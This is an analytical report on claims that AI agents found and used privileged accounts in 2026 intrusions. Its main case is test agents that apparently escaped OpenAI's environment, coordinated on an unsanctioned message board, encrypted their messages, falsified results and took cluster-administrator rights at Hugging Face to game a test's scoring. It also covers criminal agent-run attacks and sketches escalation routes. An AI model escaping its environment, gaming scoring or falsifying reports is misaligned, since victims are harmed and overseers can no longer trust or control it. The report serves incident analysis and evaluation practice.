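METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Most early coverage, including breached.company's by its own admission, described a single agent. Hugging Face's timeline also refers to "the agent".

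An agent that used a powerful account hadn't necessarily found it, because another agent could have posted the credential to the board. However, OpenAI attributes the most important steps, described below, to a single agent's run.

The presumed motive changed too. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could game it. Under either explanation, privileged accounts were only a means to that goal.

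### From a worker's identity to administrator rights

The agents got in through a worker, a program that processed datasets on one of Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. The worker had a service account, which identified it to the cluster. An agent read that account's credential and began exploring the cluster at 10:10 UTC on 11 July, according to Intelliway's summary of the timeline, *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

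trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* describes how the agent then obtained credentials for other service accounts, those of a storage driver (software that connects disks to the cluster), and asked Kubernetes to list their rights. These accounts could start programs anywhere in the cluster, and the agent immediately used that right to gain root access on machines there. This is a good example of effective privilege exceeding nominal privilege, because a storage driver doesn't sound like an administrator.

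Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called secrets. One secret the agent read held 136 keys, including the credential for a connector. The connector was part of the service Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. According to the security vendor Anzenna, a single request to that service returned its full list of clusters.

Several clusters shared the connector's identity, which belonged to a built-in Kubernetes group whose members have full administrative rights in a cluster. According to Hugging Face, as reported by trackr.live, the agent had cluster-administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

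Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the route from the first worker to the most powerful credentials into twelve steps. In ten steps, the agent read something that was already stored, and in the other two it used what it had read to create new tokens. Delinea sells software for managing privileged accounts, so this way of counting suits its business. But the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also concludes that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run programs.

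### Recognising privilege or stumbling on it

It isn't clear how much judgement the agents needed to find the connector's credential. The storage driver is the best evidence that they used some judgement, because an agent checked what particular accounts could do and acted on the answer. The published summaries don't show how many accounts it checked or whether it misjudged any.

Other evidence suggests that the agents collected data in bulk. The security company that recovered their files found that the agents had listed every secret and configuration file in the cluster. One of their tools searched the whole cluster for terms connected with the test. An agent that reads every secret will come across the powerful credential even if it does not know which one matters.

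The one-second figure also suggests that the agent was trying the credential to see where it worked, rather than knowing in advance. A language model usually needs longer than that to read one result and decide what to do next, so the agent had probably written a script that tried the credential on several clusters. Claude tested credentials in a similar way in the GTG-1002 campaign.

The agents also tried many things that didn't work. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups. Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions "failed" and "went nowhere", in Hugging Face's words, but gives no exact count. The interactive replay Hugging Face published with the timeline puts the total at 17,613, so by that account at least 8,807 actions failed.

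Those failures can't be used to calculate precision, because a typing mistake in a request isn't a false identification of an administrator. They do provide some evidence of recovery from errors. But hundreds of agents were working at once, so a route that succeeded after many failures doesn't prove that any one agent recovered well, since another agent may have had better luck.

Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, said that every destructive request the agent sent to the cloud service was in a simulation mode, which he saw as a sign of caution. A simulated request can also reveal whether an account has permission to make the real one, so the agent could have tested its permissions without damaging anything.

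The agents' activity was very uneven over time. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July, the day the agents moved from one worker into the wider cluster.

### Comparing the two companies' accounts

OpenAI describes the same part of the intrusion in different terms. It reports that shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent used the worker's credential to read the connector's secret. Around midnight, the agent listed about 54 clusters and obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one of them. Early the next day, an agent created a privileged workload (a program with access to the underlying machine) in another connected cluster.

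| Point | Hugging Face's timeline, via trackr.live and Intelliway | OpenAI's August report |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights | Two clusters within one second | Administrator-equivalent but read-only inventory access to one cluster |
| Power to change a cluster | Full rights through the shared identity | Privileged workload created in another cluster |
| Machines with root access | Eleven | At least one production machine |
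| When an agent read the secret | 20:23 UTC on 11 July | Shortly before midnight on 11 July |

The 54 clusters were entries in a list, and the agent had confirmed its rights on only a few of them. Neither company claims that the agents controlled all 54.

Hugging Face's term "administrator-equivalent" most likely describes the rights the identity had, while OpenAI's term "read-only" describes how the agent used them, which was to read an inventory. The two accounts would then be consistent, even though an administrator can also make changes. It's also possible that the access service limited the agent to reading, in which case Hugging Face's description is too strong for that cluster.

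OpenAI describes two clusters, one where the agent read the inventory and one with the privileged workload. These may be the same two that Hugging Face counted, but outsiders can't confirm this from the published descriptions. OpenAI's more detailed passage mentions a sandbox cluster and "a second connected cluster", which could bring the total to three.

The figures for root access are compatible, since "at least one" machine could mean eleven. Hugging Face could examine its own machines, while OpenAI depended more on the agents' records. The times are harder to reconcile because they differ by more than three hours. Two agents may have read the same secret, or OpenAI may mean a different secret that held the same credential.

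The security company collected files that the agents uploaded between 17:01 UTC on 11 July and 01:38 UTC on 12 July. It reports that the agents found and used an internal access service during that period, which includes the times given by the other two companies. The files came from neither of those companies, so they add a little support to the claim that agents reached the service that night.

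Breached.company overstates how well the four main accounts corroborate one another when it calls them independent. They come from Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and JFrog, whose software OpenAI's test environment used. Hugging Face and OpenAI had been exchanging information since 20 July, and OpenAI published its technical report a month after Hugging Face's timeline, so the report may have taken some details from the timeline. METR's review doesn't confirm the administrator rights, because the extent of the compromise was outside its scope.

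### A request that the cluster refused

GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, took part in the intrusion without its usual cyber filters and with reduced safeguards. One agent running this model got into a different Hugging Face worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine that worker ran on. With them, the agent could read information about its own workload and that machine, but the cluster denied its requests for wider lists of the cluster's contents and for stored secrets.

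The refusal is firmer evidence than an agent's own opinion of an account because it came from the system that enforces the rights.

An agent running the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack read the connector's secret with the worker's service account. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent made its requests with the machine's identity, which had fewer rights. It was running programs in the same kind of worker, so it may have been able to use the service account too. If so, it missed the more useful identity. But this is one agent, and METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the case doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at choosing accounts than the research model.

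### What the outside reviewers examined

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Nearly all of this material dated from 7 to 13 July.

The reviewers had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test itself had contributed. None covered how the agents decided which accounts were privileged. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

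This is a missed opportunity, because those transcripts are probably the best evidence of how an agent identifies privileged accounts. Someone with access could search the agents' reasoning for the first description of the connector's identity as an administrator. Its timing would show whether the agent recognised the privilege before trying the credential or learned of it by trying.

OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike "to validate key findings" and to help identify security improvements. It is unclear from this phrase whether those findings included the connector's rights. OpenAI lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers, and such work often stays confidential. CrowdStrike's involvement is a reason to trust OpenAI's report as a whole somewhat more, but readers can't tell which specific claims CrowdStrike validated.

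### Missing records and AI analysts

Hugging Face reconstructed the 17,600 actions from logs on the outside machine and matched them with records from its own platform. The true total may be higher, since the count includes only the actions the company could recover. The agents had encrypted many of their programs and messages, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to decipher most of them. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands.

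Hugging Face writes that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but its first notice gives no error rate. The company could check simple facts, such as when a cluster accepted a credential, against its own logs, so errors would matter more where the model had to interpret something, such as whether an action had achieved its purpose.

METR relied on AI even more heavily. Its analysts used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to produce well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, which may have made them seem more impressive or better coordinated than they were.

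To estimate how much was missing, the reviewers took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest had disappeared when the agents' computers were reset.

The agents also falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials by agents hoping to deceive the test's scoring system. In principle, the same method could put a false login or a false list of rights into a transcript. Hugging Face's own logs are therefore better evidence of what an account could do than the transcripts, which are better evidence of what the agents believed.

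Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no sign of something in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that it never happened. The agents may therefore have tested privileged identities other than the connector and the storage driver, in actions that nobody recovered.

### What each party stood to gain

Hugging Face had reason to show that it had the situation under control, and OpenAI had reason to make the damage sound limited. OpenAI's "read-only inventory access" sounds milder than Hugging Face's "cluster-admin", but OpenAI also acknowledges "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters" in the same report.

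OpenAI admitted that its agents had gained administrative access to another company's systems, and Hugging Face admitted that it had given one shared identity far too much power. Because both admissions were embarrassing to the companies that made them, the finding that agents gained administrator rights is one of the best supported in the case.

According to Anzenna, Hugging Face's monitoring correctly connected the warning signs, but no alarm reached staff in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes. Although the intrusion took place on a monitored live network, it did not test agents against defenders who respond at once.

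METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it noted otherwise. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that some decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

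### Privileged accounts in other test incidents

OpenAI's report describes two incidents on its own systems that involved privileged accounts. In one, on 26 June, agents taking the same test used a software flaw to obtain administrator credentials for Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. The flaw gave them administrator rights directly, so they didn't need to work out which existing account was privileged.

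On 19 July, agents from a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. From there they became cluster administrators in a Kubernetes service that OpenAI used. An alert about unusual identity-related activity exposed them. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

The agents could create those accounts without finding existing ones. They may have shown some skill at recognising privilege when they used the recovered key material, since they had to work out what it could be used for. METR's review excluded this incident, so the information about it comes mainly from OpenAI.

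## Attacks reconstructed by security firms

Hugging Face and OpenAI both published detailed accounts of the July 2026 intrusion. Most victims publish much less, so the public often depends on a security firm that has recovered some of the evidence. The firm may have the attackers' working files, traces from a victim's systems, or the instructions an attacker sent to a model, but it rarely has all three.

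### Operation Snowball

In November 2026, the security firm Malbear Labs described a campaign it calls Operation Snowball. An AI agent running on a DeepSeek model spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Malbear found the attacker's working directory unprotected on the internet during a routine search. The directory contained the agent's own reports and more than 70 transcripts of its sessions.

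The operator sent the agent short messages in Chinese. Some were simple prompts, such as "Go on" and "Stop" in translation. In others, the operator set a range of addresses to attack, put three machines off limits and followed up on the agent's list of weaknesses. Malbear concluded that the operator had delegated the intrusion and checked in from time to time. The messages are better evidence of autonomy than an estimate of the AI's share of the work, because Malbear could read the operator's instructions.

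When security software blocked one of its attacks, the agent changed its approach without direction from the operator. After the software blocked a tool for passing traffic through the network, the agent wrote a replacement.

According to Malbear, the transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's Active Directory data. The agent also reported reaching billing records and what Malbear describes as millions of patient records. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear doesn't say in its post whether it checked these claims with any victim, how much data the attacker took, or whether the agent broke into all 13 organisations.

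A transcript can prove that a command ran without proving that the agent's summary is true, because the scaffold records each command and its output, while the model writes the summary. Suppose an agent counts the rows in a hospital database, gets 3.2 million, and reports access to millions of patient records. A genuine transcript proves the count, but the rows could be appointments, or the database could be a test copy.

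A record of an agent reading a password doesn't prove that the agent has a domain administrator's credentials. Recorded output may also be unreliable, since agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified some of their output.

The patient database still accepted its default credentials, so getting in required little skill at finding accounts. The Active Directory data could be better evidence of that skill. If it includes group memberships and permissions, an analyst could work out which accounts were effectively privileged and compare them with any accounts the agent singled out in its transcripts. The comparison would measure the agent's precision, and perhaps its recall, in a real organisation. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't mention such a comparison.

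Other attackers have left similar records. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes more than 1,000 recovered sessions. In some of them, an attacker used Claude to look for credentials and administrator sessions, and the agent again wrote its own reports on the victims. VPNCentral is summarising other people's investigation, so its account is better treated as a lead than as evidence of what the agent achieved.

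### The PaperCut campaign

On 31 August 2026, an attacker began using AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, which is print management software. GreyNoise, which studies attackers through a network of internet sensors, says the attacker probably speaks Russian. It reports that the attacker used hundreds of AI agents, running a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software, to break into at least 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries.

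Starting from an empty workspace, the attacker reached a first real victim in just under four hours and became domain administrator there a little over two hours later. At an American high school, the attacker went from initial access to domain administrator in seven minutes.

| Stage | Victims | Share of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 440 | 100% |
| Credentials collected | 280 | 64% |
| System or domain secrets collected | 147 | 33% |
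| Domain administrator | 12 | 3% |

GreyNoise's range of five to 144 minutes for reaching domain administrator covers only the 12 successes. The attacker didn't immediately follow up every break-in and may have returned to some victims later, so the 3% isn't a success rate.

GreyNoise's figures are also inconsistent about one of the 12 domain takeovers. Its timeline places the first at an Australian victim, but its table of victims by country lists none in Australia. The country totals add up to 12 without it, so either the table assigns that victim to another country or the true total is at least 13.

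The attackers reached domain administrator in three ways:

- On some servers, they recovered a privileged account's credentials and used them to reach the server that controls the domain.
- On others, they exploited old flaws that the victim had not patched.
- Where PaperCut ran on the domain's controlling server, or under a domain administrator's service account, they simply added an account of their own to the administrators' group.

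Only the first of these routes would normally require finding an existing privileged account, and a script could do that by trying every credential it recovered. GreyNoise doesn't report how many of the 12 takeovers used each route. The attackers also started with much more access than an employee's password would give an intruder, because PaperCut runs by default with the highest local rights on a Windows server and usually has a connection to Active Directory.

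### Agents or scripts?

A second firm, Blackpoint Cyber, investigated the same campaign, starting from a victim's server. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how the company stopped one of the attacks, traced it to the attacker's machine and found an open directory of working files. The files included notes on finished work, problems and next steps, which an AI assistant had apparently written for its own later sessions.

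Blackpoint describes a smaller role for AI than GreyNoise does. Conventional programs carried out much of the work. One was designed to process up to 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. AI helped write these programs, diagnose failures and decide what to change. Blackpoint concludes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation".

An agent that writes a program to break into hundreds of servers doesn't necessarily examine the accounts on each one. In the takeovers, the program tried to create an administrator account as a standard step. In one batch of 291 failures, it ran commands on 60 servers but couldn't create the account. At least 17 of those couldn't reach the expected domain, and seven didn't run Windows. The program would have avoided some of these attempts if it had first checked what its current account could do.

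GreyNoise reports that the attackers got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Either hundreds of agents working in parallel or Blackpoint's 200-target program could do that, so the speed alone doesn't show which of them made the decisions.

The working files show the system correcting a false success. One check was meant to confirm that the attackers had opened a session on a victim's machine. It was matching text in the attackers' own command file, so it could report success before any session existed. A later version required evidence of a real session. ARTEMIS's checks had missed a comparable mistake on the Stanford network.

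People also intervened. Blackpoint found a note that the user had interrupted a scan, and GreyNoise's timeline shows the attacker receiving a request for permission to continue at 16:04 on the first day. The next entry is almost five minutes later. Someone watching only the network traffic couldn't have told whether the agent was waiting for a person or working during that gap.

GreyNoise treats the campaign's choice of victims as a sign that agents strayed from their instructions. The attacker had excluded 28 countries, but 20 of the 440 victims were in those countries, nine of them in South Africa. But Blackpoint's files show that the exclusions changed during the campaign, including a later instruction to keep four countries out of new lists. An agent may have ignored the rule, but a program working from an older target list would have produced the same result.

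Each report supports the other's finding that the campaign took place and used AI. However, the reports are not fully independent, because both cover the same attacker's server, and GreyNoise's detailed timeline of the workspace suggests that the company saw some of the same files.

### JADEPUFFER and the 31-second repair

The security company Sysdig uses the name JADEPUFFER for an attacker that encrypted a victim's data and demanded payment. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case of a language model running ransomware from start to finish.

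The agent first broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords and keys, and picked out files whose names suggested they contained credentials. It then used that server to attack a second one, which hosted a database and a service that stored other programs' settings.

The agent connected to the second server as the database's root user, the most powerful account there. Clark doesn't know where the agent got those credentials. It then added an administrator to the settings service, but its first login attempt failed. It sent a repaired version 31 seconds later, and the login worked 11 seconds after that.

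The agent had therefore created a privileged account and confirmed that it worked, without having to recognise an existing one. Obtaining the root credentials was more relevant to identifying privileged accounts, but Sysdig couldn't observe that step. If the operator supplied them, a person had already provided the most important account.

Clark's evidence comes from the programs that passed through the first server. He mentions text planted for the attacker and a stolen file that stayed inside a "jail", so that server was probably a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do. The credentials the agent collected there may have been bait. A real company's server would have been a better test of whether the agent could find useful accounts, but its owner probably wouldn't have recorded the attack in as much detail.

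The agent claimed in its comments that it had already backed up the victim's data to another machine. Clark found no evidence of a copy and treats the claim as unverified. He also cautions that the ransom note may have overstated the strength of the encryption.

Most of what outsiders know about JADEPUFFER comes from Sysdig, according to WatchGuard's *Ransomware*. Brandefense (2026) also warns that the case rests on a single vendor's report, which no government agency or other independent authority has confirmed. Sysdig sells attack detection software, so it has a commercial interest in the story, although the timestamps and code samples in its report make the technical account more persuasive.

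### Inferring autonomy from speed and code style

Clark gives four reasons to believe that an AI agent ran the attack without a person: the agent's code included explanations of what it did, the agent repaired failures quickly, it reacted to the planted text, and the ransom note contained an odd payment address. These are good reasons to think that a language model took part, but weaker evidence that nobody was supervising it.

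Language models often add comments explaining why each line of code is there, while people rarely annotate code they will use only once. But a person who copies code from a chatbot and runs it leaves the same comments.

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes a June 2026 intrusion in which an attacker used stolen credentials to open a remote desktop session on a company's server and, within minutes, ran a script that mapped Active Directory. Huntress rebuilt the script from the victim's logs. The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that somebody had asked a chatbot to correct earlier versions. The script also contained five ways of finding the domain controller, and its example server name had not been replaced.

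Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated", which is a little too strong, because people also copy templates and forget to fill them in, and Huntress didn't recover a conversation with a chatbot. The script probably came from an AI, but Huntress describes a person running the attack. Code style therefore can't show whether JADEPUFFER acted independently or a person was using AI-written code.

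Speed is better evidence, because a person could hardly have read the error, worked out its cause and typed a corrected 15-line program in 31 seconds. However, an operator could have approved an agent's correction in that time, or watched while the agent continued without needing approval.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a repair this fast would happen in 60% of comparable attacks by an unsupervised agent, 30% of those by an agent with a person approving its actions, and 0.1% of those by a person writing the code by hand. If all three explanations were equally likely beforehand, observing the repair would change their probabilities to 67% for an unsupervised agent, 33% for a supervised one and 0.1% for a person. One observation can therefore nearly rule out manual typing while leaving human supervision quite likely.

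Clark reports similar corrections throughout the attack and more than 600 programs in a "compressed window". Approving each of them separately would have been a lot of work for one person, which makes close supervision less likely. But he doesn't say how long the window was, and a person could still have set the goal, supplied the root credentials and approved only the most important steps.

The agent's reaction to the planted text rules out a simple scanner, but a person could have read the text and reacted the same way. The payment address doesn't favor either explanation. It appears as an example in Bitcoin documentation, so the model may have remembered it from its training data, but it also belongs to a working wallet that the operator could have chosen. Clark says he can't tell which, because he never saw the agent's instructions.

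Researchers can test such signs on attacks where they already know the answer. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) tested its detection methods on prototype hacking agents before putting a decoy server on the internet. It compared hidden instructions that might reveal a language model and looked for response times that separate AI agents from other attackers. A similar test with supervised and unsupervised agents would show how often each kind makes a repair within 31 seconds. Clark's report does not include this comparison.

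Long pauses, such as the GTG-1002 group's nights and weekends off, would also be informative. A firm that publishes only the fastest 31 seconds of an attack omits the periods when a person was most likely to have made a decision.

An agent that works independently can still fail. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found an operator who directed a DeepSeek agent through the messaging service Telegram. The agent looked for targets, collected exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention, but its first attempts to break in failed.

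### Captured instructions

In the summer of 2026, Symantec recorded an attack agent's full instructions but didn't see the agent carry them out, which is almost the reverse of Sysdig's case. Symantec published its findings on 21 October.

Symantec set up a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. According to Infosecurity Magazine, attackers look for such services to run their agents on somebody else's model and avoid the cost and a ban. The attacker sent the decoy instructions meant for a real model, so Symantec could see what the attacker wanted, which Sysdig could not.

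The instructions described about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, breaking into websites, stealing databases and harvesting credentials. They allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The attacker set that limit, and it doesn't show how many actions the agent took, if any. The honeypot didn't run the tools, so no victim's system sent back results and the agent had no occasion to choose an account.

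The captured instructions show that somebody designed an agent to steal credentials without asking for approval. They may also include an order to seek out administrators or a rule for ranking accounts, but Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report either. Even such a rule would show only what the attacker hoped the agent could do. To measure whether the agent succeeds, a honeypot would have to offer it a realistic set of accounts and record which ones it chose.

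### AI-assisted account discovery

The script in Huntress' case listed users, groups, computers and links to other domains, and wrote the results to separate files. None of the files Huntress names is a list of privileged accounts. Someone could have used the group data to find administrators, but about half an hour later the intruder moved on to a tool for copying files to cloud storage and then looked for more shared folders.

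This makes it a clear example of AI-assisted account discovery. The AI probably wrote the script, while a person decided when to run it and what to do with the output. Older mapping software could do everything the script did, but the script was new, so security programs that recognise BloodHound's files might have missed it. Sophos found a similar combination on an attacker's device, where the partly AI-written tools included an automated panel for exploring Active Directory.

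The incident-response company Sygnia reported a closer example of identifying privilege. An attacker spread through a large Amazon cloud environment in about 72 hours, apparently with help from AI. The Hacker News quotes Sygnia as saying the attacker "appeared to quickly determine" each new access key's permissions, the resources it could reach and the most valuable next steps.

Much of establishing effective privilege is working out what a key can do and how to use it. But Sygnia inferred the attacker's reasoning from what happened next, and an attacker who tried every key on every service could look equally well informed to someone who saw only the successes. The Hacker News doesn't report whether an AI or a person assessed the permissions, or how often the assessment was wrong.

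| Case | Recovered evidence | Privileged access | Who or what chose the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Snowball | Agent transcripts and reports | Credentials and directory data extracted | Not reported |
| PaperCut | Attacker's files and network observations | Domain administrator at 12 victims | Not reported; two of three routes needed little or no choice |
| JADEPUFFER | Programs sent through the first server | New administrator account, confirmed by login | Agent created it; source of root credentials unknown |
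| Symantec's honeypot | Agent's instructions | None shown | No account to choose |
| Huntress | Script rebuilt from logs | Users and groups listed | Not reported |
| Sygnia | Actions in the victim's cloud | Permissions of new keys apparently assessed | AI or person, unclear |

The published reports on these cases do not list the accounts that an agent judged to be privileged, so nobody can calculate precision or recall from them. Snowball's transcripts are the most promising source for such a list. The JADEPUFFER and PaperCut cases also show why attackers may not need to identify existing privileged accounts: they can create their own administrator account once they control a powerful enough system.

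### Google's assessments during 2026

Google's threat researchers see evidence from many intrusions, including those investigated by Mandiant, the company's incident-response business. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware writing. By May, the group was describing a shift towards using generative models on an "industrial scale".

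In September, Google said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. CyberInsider reports more narrowly that Google had not seen a system both discover and exploit previously unknown flaws by itself.

Two months later, Google said it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the evidence came from an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent. The system compared popular web applications before and after security updates, looked for the flaw each update fixed, then wrote and ran a program to exploit it.

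Whether the November finding contradicts Google's September statement depends on which version of that statement is accurate. If Google meant any fully autonomous attack, the finding at least partly reverses the statement. If Google meant only attacks on previously unknown flaws, it doesn't, because exploit_agent worked from flaws that developers had already fixed. The September statement also covers only what Google had observed, so it doesn't refute Sysdig's July claim about JADEPUFFER.

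The steps that Help Net Security describes as happening without a human are finding a flaw and breaking in through it. Both come before an intruder starts comparing accounts inside a network. The server also held data stolen from victims, but the article doesn't mention the agent identifying administrators, gaining more rights or moving to other systems.

Google's September findings dealt more directly with accounts. In one case, an attacker used a group of agents to harvest thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems on their own. In another, a system organised and validated more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as keys for cloud services. Even if all of them worked, the attacker would still need to find out which ones controlled anything important. Neither Help Net Security nor CyberInsider describes a ranking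 by privilege.

### The FBI's alert on ARTEX

Google also reported that attackers had begun using open-source AI systems built for penetration testing. The FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, on 13 November 2026. According to Help Net Security, the bureau warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors.

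The alert is useful evidence from outside the security industry that criminals or spies are using such agents on real targets. But an attacker who uses ARTEX against an organisation may not get in, and one who gets in may not find its privileged accounts. Help Net Security's summary of the alert doesn't give the number of successful intrusions, describe how closely people supervised the tool, or mention privileged accounts.

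## Standards for judging a claim

No published standard seems to exist for judging a claim that an AI agent identified privileged accounts. Intelligence agencies have rules for grading sources and expressing uncertainty, and government institutes and researchers have published guidance on testing AI models, but each covers only part of the problem.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, leaves out tests of agents and the interpretation of results, the two parts a reader would need here. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sought comments on its own draft guide until 31 March 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI's announcement of the draft, describes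 consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST has also launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, but it will start with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Rating the source and the statement

Intelligence analysts often use the Admiralty code, which rates a source and its statement separately. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends it for judging reports about cyber threats. Valentina Dragos has posted the definitions from a 2003 NATO agreement. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if it has no track record. The statement gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if there is no basis for judging it.

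An analyst assessing Anthropic's statement that Claude identified high-privilege accounts would give the company a B if they considered it usually reliable. The statement itself might get a 3, "possibly true", because it is consistent with what else is known about agents but nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed it. MITRE's entry on the campaign wouldn't raise this to a 1, which requires information from a separate source. Similarly, Guru and colleagues worked with Verizon to include some results from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, so that report doesn't independently confirm those results.

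An analyst should treat the agent as a source and rate its statements separately from the developer's, because Anthropic can accurately report what Claude wrote in a summary even if the summary is wrong.

The NATO definitions work less well for new capabilities. A statement gets a 4, "doubtful", if it tends to conflict with the way an intelligence target has behaved before. Happe and Cito's agent had compromised only a few accounts per run in GOAD, so an analyst applying this rule in 2025 would have had reason to doubt a report that an agent had taken over all three domains, although their newer agent did so the following year.

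*Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, also sets rules for expressing uncertainty. It defines terms such as "likely" (55–80%) and "very likely" (80–95%). Likelihood refers to an event, while confidence refers to the basis for the judgement, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. They must also describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations.

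Under these rules, an analyst might write: "Claude very likely read tables of user accounts. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because Anthropic held records of the sessions but has not published them." The analyst couldn't responsibly add that Claude likely picked out most of the privileged accounts, because no published evidence shows what share it found.

Confidence levels are the weakest part of the system. A National Intelligence University critique, released in 2024 but written about five years earlier, found that the 2007 version of the directive never defined them and that agencies used different criteria. The 2015 version didn't end the confusion and still doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. Anthropic likewise didn't define the "high confidence" with which it attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so readers can't tell what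 would have made it moderate.

### Valid tasks and valid scoring

According to NIST, an evaluation's tasks and scoring must measure what the evaluator intended, and models must not be able to game them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that evaluators should define the ability precisely and measure its components separately. For privileged accounts, those components are the five steps from listing accounts to using them. A score for domain takeover doesn't separate these steps. For tests of agents, the Network refers evaluators to other guidance, including METR's example protocol and a paper by Zhu and colleagues on building rigorous agent benchmarks.

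CAISI found both kinds of failure in its own cyber tests. In one benchmark, two OpenAI models searched the internet for published solutions and submitted the answers. In another, several models produced the required effect on a server without exploiting the software flaw the task was meant to test. GOAD scores carry similar risks, because walkthroughs are public and some routes to a takeover don't require the agent to choose an account.

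Errors in a test can also make agents look worse than they are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a test of airline customer service. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. An incomplete list of privileged accounts would have a similar effect.

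Evaluators who report only recall need to limit how many accounts an agent can name, because otherwise the agent could get a perfect score by naming every account on the network.

In comments on CAISI's draft, researchers at Princeton University argue that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. If an agent finds the right account in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, it has only about a 33% chance of succeeding in all of five runs. A defender who depends on the agent every week needs more consistency than that, though an intruder might not.

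### Disclosing budgets and safeguards

A success rate means little without the test conditions. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give a good example of what to disclose. In their cyber test, agents attempted each of 40 tasks ten times. They could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, had no time limit and could submit any number of answers. The paper also describes the agents' tools and what the evaluators told the agents about the task.

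For a claim about privileged accounts, evaluators should also report what access the agent started with, whether it received a map of the network, and which safeguards were on. When Dubois and colleagues investigated an unexpectedly low score, they found that agents had refused some steps or stopped halfway. Someone who saw only the score could have mistaken those refusals for a lack of skill.

CAISI recommends that evaluators share transcripts where they can, and otherwise suggests publishing the test's configuration and the method they used to look for cheating. Readers can use the configuration to see what a result applies to, but without the transcripts they still have to trust the evaluator about what happened in the run.

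### Reviewing transcripts

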